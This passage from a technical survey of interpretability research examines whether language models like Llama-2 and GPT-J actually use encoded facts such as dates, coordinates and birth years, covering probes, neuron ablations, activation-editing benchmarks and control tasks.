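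Researchers selected a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B that has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the decade. They then fixed the neuron's value on every token, and repeated this for a range of values. This was enough to change the predicted decade for all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book). For comparison, they ran the same test on nine other neurons in the layer.

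They also set neurons to zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text. For two space neurons and two time neurons, they published the ten places in the text where the loss rose most. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so an increase of 2.1 means this probability fell to about an eighth of its original value.

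Without one of the space neurons, the model did worst on text about climates. Seven of the ten worst cases were codes from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna, and the other three were a month or part of a temperature. Without the other space neuron, five of the worst cases had "Europe" as the correct next token, as in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

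The time neurons had a less obvious effect. Most of the affected tokens were the beginnings of song and album titles, often from the early 1990s for one of the neurons. For the other neuron, which had shifted the decades, only two of the ten worst cases were parts of a year. That neuron may help the model recall works from a particular period, or it may have more to do with music releases than with dates in general.

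Gurnee and Tegmark describe the existence of neurons aligned with their probes as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. Their experiments show that such a neuron can affect a date in the output, but they covered only four of Llama-2-7B's roughly 350,000 MLP neurons. The ten worst cases are also weak evidence of a neuron's usual role, since they come from the extreme end of a large body of text. Removing a neuron shows that it contributes to a prediction, but not that the model relies on the whole direction the probe found.

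### Pushing cities across the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited coordinates by using a probe's own errors. They worked with two small models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion), and with cities in 100 countries. If $L$ is the distance or squared error between the probe's prediction and a target location, one step of the edit is

$$h \rightarrow h - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

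Subtracting the derivative from the activation $h$ moves the probe's prediction closer to the target, and adding it moves the prediction away. With a linear probe, both edits move the activation along the probe's weights.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer, then edited the city's activation in an earlier layer. Moving the activation towards the city's true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving it away made it less accurate, and adding random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

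These results show that the change remains detectable by the classifier after the later layers. They don't show that the model uses the change, because the classifier is a second probe. Accuracy also improved partly because the researchers supplied each city's correct location through the edit.

The second experiment tested how editing a city's encoded location changed GPT-Neo's own predictions. Given a prompt stating that a city "is located in the country of", the model had to produce the first token of the country's name. The researchers edited the last token of the city's name at layer 12, in 80 steps. Edits towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand. Edits away from them lowered it by 0.4959, almost to zero. Chen and colleagues think extra spatial information could hardly help because the model was already close to its best possible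 performance, while removing this information did great damage.

But the two edits probably differed greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, each step changes the distance to the target by a fixed fraction, so steps towards the target shrink and steps away from it grow. If each step changes the error by 10%, then 80 steps towards the target leave $0.9^{80} \approx 0.0002$ of the original error, while 80 steps away multiply it by $1.1^{80}$, or about 2,050. A change that large, in almost any direction, could ruin the prediction. Chen and colleagues report a comparison with random noise for the classifier, but not for this experiment.

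They also compared two kinds of probe, one trained on squared errors in latitude and longitude and the other on distances across a globe. The DeBERTa classifier's accuracy was 0.025 higher with edits based on the globe probe. They interpret this as a sign that the model represents the Earth's geometry. Because the two probes produce different edits even for the same target, the gain could also come from the size or path of the edit.

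A clearer test of whether GPT-Neo uses the encoded coordinates would be to edit the coordinates for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires and check whether the model's own output places Tokyo in Argentina. The published experiments show that GPT-Neo's answers depend on the edited activation, but not that moving the coordinates to another country changes the answer to match.

### Changing one attribute without the others

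*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how precisely an edit changes an attribute. It covers 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, as well as verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. For laureates, they are birth year, country of birth, gender, field and award year.

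RAVEL copies part of the activation from one prompt into another. To test a proposed direction or subspace for continents, it takes the value from "Tokyo is a large city" and inserts it while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same edit in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

This design has the advantage of inserting a value from a real input. Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions set activations to values that no input would ever produce. Holding a neuron at a fixed value on every token, or pushing a city's coordinates away from the truth for 80 steps, can easily produce such values.

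The benchmark has two scores. Cause is the share of cases in which an edit changes the intended attribute to that of the other entity. Iso is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}}{2}$$

An edit that changes the continent in 80% of cases and leaves the other attributes intact in 60% scores 0.8 for Cause and 0.6 for Iso, which average to 0.7. Doing nothing scores 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, or 0.5 overall. Replacing one city's whole representation with another's would also score 0.5 if it always worked and the two cities had no attributes in common. The edit success of an LRE corresponds to Cause alone, so a method can have nearly perfect edit success and still score no better overall than doing nothing.

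Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding a subspace for an attribute in Llama2-7B. They tested the methods on entities or prompts held out from training, and mostly on facts that the model already answered correctly. Some methods choose the subspace by how well the attribute can be read from it. For example, one finds the directions whose removal makes it hardest for a linear classifier to recover the attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the subspace on edits, adjusting it so that inserting values from another prompt produces the desired answer. The researchers extended DAS to also reward leaving other attributes unchanged, and this version did best.

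As with Popper's birth year, the directions that best reveal an attribute need not be the best ones for changing it. A perfect score may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so moving Paris to Asia while keeping it in France requires a combination that the model has never had to represent. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not separate two attributes completely, and they treat such a finding as information about how the model organizes its knowledge.

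*SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *MIB* (2025) combines it with several other tasks to compare methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour. In MIB, DAS was again the best method for finding a variable inside a model, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

### Edits through dormant directions

Even a precise edit can mislead if it makes the model do something it doesn't normally do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this can happen when the edited subspace combines two directions. One carries the attribute but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but normally doesn't vary with the attribute.

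Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every musician, but a later layer would produce "guitar" if it were negative. The model gets the musician's instrument from somewhere else. Now take the part of a guitarist's activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and put it into a trumpeter's activation in place of the corresponding part:

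$$(1,\ 0) - (0.5,\ 0.5) + (-0.5,\ -0.5) = (0,\ -1)$$

The second entry is now negative, so the model answers "guitar". The edit appears to show that the model reads the instrument along the diagonal, although it uses neither entry for real musicians. Replacing the trumpeter's whole activation with the guitarist's, (−1, 0), would have no effect. If editing a subspace works better than replacing the whole activation, the model may not normally use that subspace.

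Some methods are more likely to have this problem than others. DAS is at risk because it searches for any subspace that produces the desired output. In the example, partial least squares would give no weight to the second entry, because that entry never varies and so can't vary with the attribute. An inverted LRE would use only the second entry, because derivatives measure how later layers would respond to a change in an entry, even if that entry never varies between real musicians. This makes Hernandez and colleagues' comparison with the whole swap more valuable. The swap also changed the model's answers, so the activations at those names carry information that the model uses, but the comparison doesn't prove that the inverted LRE acts through the same directions as the swap.

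In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on RAVEL, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. The dispute is partly about which explanations should count as illusions, and the arithmetic of the two-entry example holds on either view.

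## From decodable to used

Concluding that a model uses people's birth years because a probe can decode them requires three assumptions. The probe must find the year in the activations rather than learn it during its own training, later layers must read the year from those activations, and what they read must affect the answer in question. For example, a model could use Karl Popper's birth year to state when he was born but not to answer whether he was older than someone else.

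### Probes that learn random labels

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect how much the probe can learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training probes on meaningless labels. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which tag. Its selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

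$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large MLP learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is little evidence about what ELMo encodes.

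Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe memorise tags.

Accuracy on random tags may depend on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection to control tasks. Its own probing method reached 74% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. Each random tag depends only on the word, and activations encode which word they belong to.

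Control tasks need adjusting for people and places. Most words in Hewitt and Liang's test sentences also occurred in the training sentences, so memorising their random labels helped. A good test of a coordinate probe uses only new names, and no probe can predict a random label for a name it has never seen. Liétard and colleagues used probes fitted to shuffled coordinates as their control. If the test cities are new to such a probe, it can do little better than predict an average location. A probe fitted to the true coordinates that beats this control shows that the activations contain some geographic information, but not whether they encode more than the country.

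A stricter control would give each country a random latitude and assign it to all the country's places. In the earlier example of two French and two Norwegian cities whose activations encode only the country, a linear probe would learn the random latitudes perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, compared with 0.84 for the real ones. Its selectivity would be −0.16, which shows that the probe needs only the country. Another control shuffles the real latitudes among the places within each country. In the example, the score would stay at 0.84, because the activations contain no information about the order of places within a country.

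*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies both designs to a different problem. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on the activation's position in the reasoning, so a probe could rely on position just as a coordinate probe could rely on the country. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled version, so they had found more than the position. Barenholtz's tests of order within countries similarly suggest that probes for Llama's coordinates find more than the country.

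### Information that the task does not need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that activations genuinely encode a property. But a model can encode a property without relying on it.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows this with models trained on different versions of a task. In some versions the right answer depended on a property such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular, and in others it did not. In one experiment the models also learned their word vectors from scratch, so they could not inherit information about tense from earlier training. Probes recovered each property about equally well whether or not the task required it.

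*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property from the activations and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Applied to linguistic properties in BERT, this test showed that a high probe score did not mean the model used the property to predict words.

A simple linear way to remove what a probe with weights $w$ reads from an activation $h$ is

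$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), a probe predicts birth year from the first entry, and later layers use only the second. Removing the probe's direction, $w = (1, 0)$, changes the activation to (0, 1). The probe can no longer recover the year, but the model's output stays the same. An attribute in a real model usually lies along several directions, so researchers may have to fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no new probe does better than chance.

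Each outcome of such a test has an alternative explanation. If the output gets worse, the removal may have destroyed other information along the same directions. Removing a historical figure's birth year, for example, could also remove clues to the language the person wrote in. Removing an equal number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from the size of the change alone, but does not rule out such overlap. An unchanged output is as hard to interpret as a failed edit, because the model may have another copy of the attribute, for instance in a nonlinear form.

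Barenholtz removed country information from Llama's activations in a similar way, but then fitted a new probe to what was left. To test whether Llama uses this information, he would have had to let the model continue from the altered activations and check whether it made more mistakes about where places are.

### The order in which a model learned its facts

A model can even encode when it learned about someone. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B further on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, in sequence. Each set covered 2,600 people, according to Krasheninnikov's 2026 slides on the paper, and no person appeared in more than one set. To keep the model from using what it had already learned about these people, the researchers replaced each name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf" or "prickly cyan mouse".

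The researchers then asked the model new questions, such as what "sjdhf" meant, and fitted linear probes to its activations. When tested on people left out of the fitting, the probes distinguished those in the earliest training set from those in the latest with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the probes' labels, and also when they trained the model on all six sets mixed together from the start. The result therefore depends on the order of training and not on an accidental difference between the sets. A version with Llama 3.1 8B and a training method that needed less compute reached about 85%.

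The average activations for the six sets also lay roughly along a line, in the order the model was trained on them. When the researchers trained the model on an old set again, its average moved to the recent end. Training longer on a set moved its average in the same direction, so position on the line does not reflect only how recently the model was trained on a set.

After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, a newly fitted probe still distinguished the earliest set from the latest with about 63% accuracy, though nothing in this training rewarded the model for keeping the sets apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training may exert no pressure to remove a distinction that does no harm. If so, the order of learning would be a good example of information that can be decoded but that the model does not use.

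The model might still use the direction in a way the researchers did not test. A direction that separates names the model has seen from those it has not also puts the six sets in the right order, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that both directions may reflect some notion of confidence. When they compared early and late names with similar activation sizes and similarly confident predictions, the probes still worked in most positions, so simple measures of confidence do not fully explain the result.

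They also tested whether the model could report the order. After training a model on two sets in succession, they trained it on labelled examples to answer which set a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of names outside those examples, so the model's own layers can learn to read the information and turn it into an answer. However, this training used the same kind of labels used to fit a probe, and it may have created the connection between the direction and the output. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore do not claim that models use the information in normal operation.

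### True answers behind false outputs

Hernandez and colleagues created a situation in which GPT-J's activations encode an answer that its output does not give. Their tool, the attribute lens, applies the LRE for one relation to any activation $h$ and decodes the result with the decoder head $D$:

$$D(\text{LRE}(h))$$

The lens for sports, applied to every token and layer of "Bill Bradley was a", reveals basketball, which Bradley played before he became a US senator. The lens for universities reveals Princeton, where he studied. The lenses can reveal these attributes even if neither is the next word of the sentence.

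To separate the encoded answer from the output, the researchers wrote prompts meant to make GPT-J give a false answer. One kind states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states the falsehood once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that GPT-J otherwise gets right. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England". The table shows how often the true answer ranked in the top one, two or three.

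| Bait | Readout | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| "Repeat exactly" | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The true capital is often decodable at "England" even though GPT-J almost never outputs it. Some of the lens's success probably comes from its anchor, which favours common answers. Hernandez and colleagues describe the lens as a way to identify falsehoods that contradict a model's knowledge. But "Oslo" is a reasonable continuation of these prompts, because they set up a repetition rather than a fact about England.

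The results also do not establish that the true answer has no effect on the output. After a repeated falsehood, GPT-J ranked the true answer second in 31% of cases. The encoded capital may have raised the score of "London" without outweighing the tendency to copy "Oslo", or "London" may have ranked high just because it is a well-known capital. Changing the last "England" to "France" could distinguish these explanations. If this edit raised "Paris" to second place, GPT-J would be using the encoded capital even though its top answer was still "Oslo".

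### Edits where the readout is poor

It is also common for edits to succeed where readout is poor. In GPT-J, the LRE for the country a food comes from matches the model's answer for only 51% of foods, but edits based on the same LRE succeed 97% of the time. The figures are 44% and 89% for the country a city is in, and 29% and 76% for the task a tool performs. Judging these relations by readout alone would greatly underestimate how well a linear change can control the answer.

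Relations with higher faithfulness still tend to have higher edit success. The correlation between the two scores was 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's settings for edit success, and 0.74 when they chose them for faithfulness. Part of the difference comes from deeper layers, where an LRE can often still decode an attribute that an edit no longer changes.

### Comparing two birth years

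In all these edits, the model has to name the attribute itself. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models also use encoded numbers to make comparisons, such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. The group, which includes Heinzerling and Inui, used a similar method to find and edit directions for birth year, death year and latitude.

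The researchers selected people and places for which Llama 3 8B correctly stated the relevant number, such as a birth year or latitude. They then asked it 5,000 yes-or-no questions comparing pairs of them, in ten wordings. With the best wording, the model answered about 75% of the questions on birth and death years correctly, but only 56% of those on latitude, where guessing would give 50%. So Llama could barely tell which of two places was further north, even when it could state both latitudes.

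They fitted five directions to the activations at both names, using the questions the model answered correctly. The directions accounted for over 80% of the variance in each of the three attributes. They then moved the activation at the last token of the second name along the first direction.

For birth and death years, the edits changed a much larger share of answers than edits along random directions did. For latitude, the gap was much smaller. So although latitude is easy to decode from these prompts, there is little evidence that Llama uses it to compare places.

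The edits had an effect only in roughly the first half of the layers. This fits Agarwal's finding that information from the name has reached the end of the prompt by the late layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results for birth years, but Qwen's are harder to interpret because it answered at most 58% of the comparisons correctly.

El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts a number for each person and then uses those numbers to answer. Their measure cannot establish this, because it counts a change in the answer in either direction. Suppose an edit gives Messi a later birth year. If the model compares the two years, the answer to "Was Ronaldo born before Messi?" may change from "No" to "Yes" but never from "Yes" to "No". The measure would give the same score to an edit that changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

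Even a count of changes that go the right way would not rule out that a direction fitted to birth years partly encodes a preliminary "Yes". Once the model has processed "Messi", it can start working out the answer, which is related to Messi's birth year. If people are paired at random and their birth years are evenly spread, the correlation between the second person's birth year and the answer "Yes" is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. Fitting the direction to both names reduces the risk of picking up this preliminary answer, because the model has not yet seen the second person when it processes the first.

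Reversing the question would help show whether the edit changes Messi's encoded birth year or only makes the model favour "Yes". If it changes the birth year, it should push the model towards "Yes" when asked whether Ronaldo was born before Messi and towards "No" when asked whether Ronaldo was born after Messi. If it only favours "Yes", it should push both answers towards "Yes". All ten wordings of the birth-year question ask whether the first person was born earlier, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

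### Comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, give a reason to doubt that such comparisons always depend on numbers. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare entities on ten attributes, including city population and mountain elevation. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the numbers themselves.

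Ranking the two items in each pair by the numbers the model gave for them was consistently more accurate than asking the model to compare them directly. The smallest models did barely better than chance on direct comparisons. Missing knowledge cannot explain this gap, because the models could produce numbers that gave more accurate rankings.

Lehmann and colleagues found that three other cues influence the answers: the order of the two names, each entity's popularity on Wikipedia, and how closely its static word embedding resembles those of words such as "longest". In real data these cues often favor the right answer, since the highest mountain is also the most famous. They therefore selected comparisons in which each cue, and the model's own numbers, were right half the time and independent of one another. They then divided the accuracy when a cue favored the right answer by the accuracy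 when it did not.

The order of the names had the largest effect in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position it favoured. The corresponding ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. For the models' own numbers, the ratio rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest. In the smallest models, a simple formula based on name order, popularity and word associations predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did.

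Larger models also relied on their numbers more selectively. Lehmann and colleagues looked at comparisons where the numbers and the cues supported different answers. In 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two numbers was 0.79 standard deviations larger when the answer followed the numbers than when it followed the cues. In 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only 0.04. This pattern is sensible because even rough estimates give the right order when two numbers are far apart.

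Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their answers still often disagreed with the numbers the models gave elsewhere. In many of the reasoning texts inspected, the model seemed to choose an answer before it produced any numbers.

These experiments measure only the models' outputs, and they don't cover birth years or latitudes. The number a model states in one prompt may also differ from what its activations encode in another. Lehmann and colleagues suggest testing whether changing the numerical knowledge inside a model would change its comparisons. For example, researchers could edit a city's encoded population, then prompt the model for the population and for a comparison with another city. If the stated number changed but the comparison did not, the model would be using the encoded population to state the number but not to compare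 the cities.
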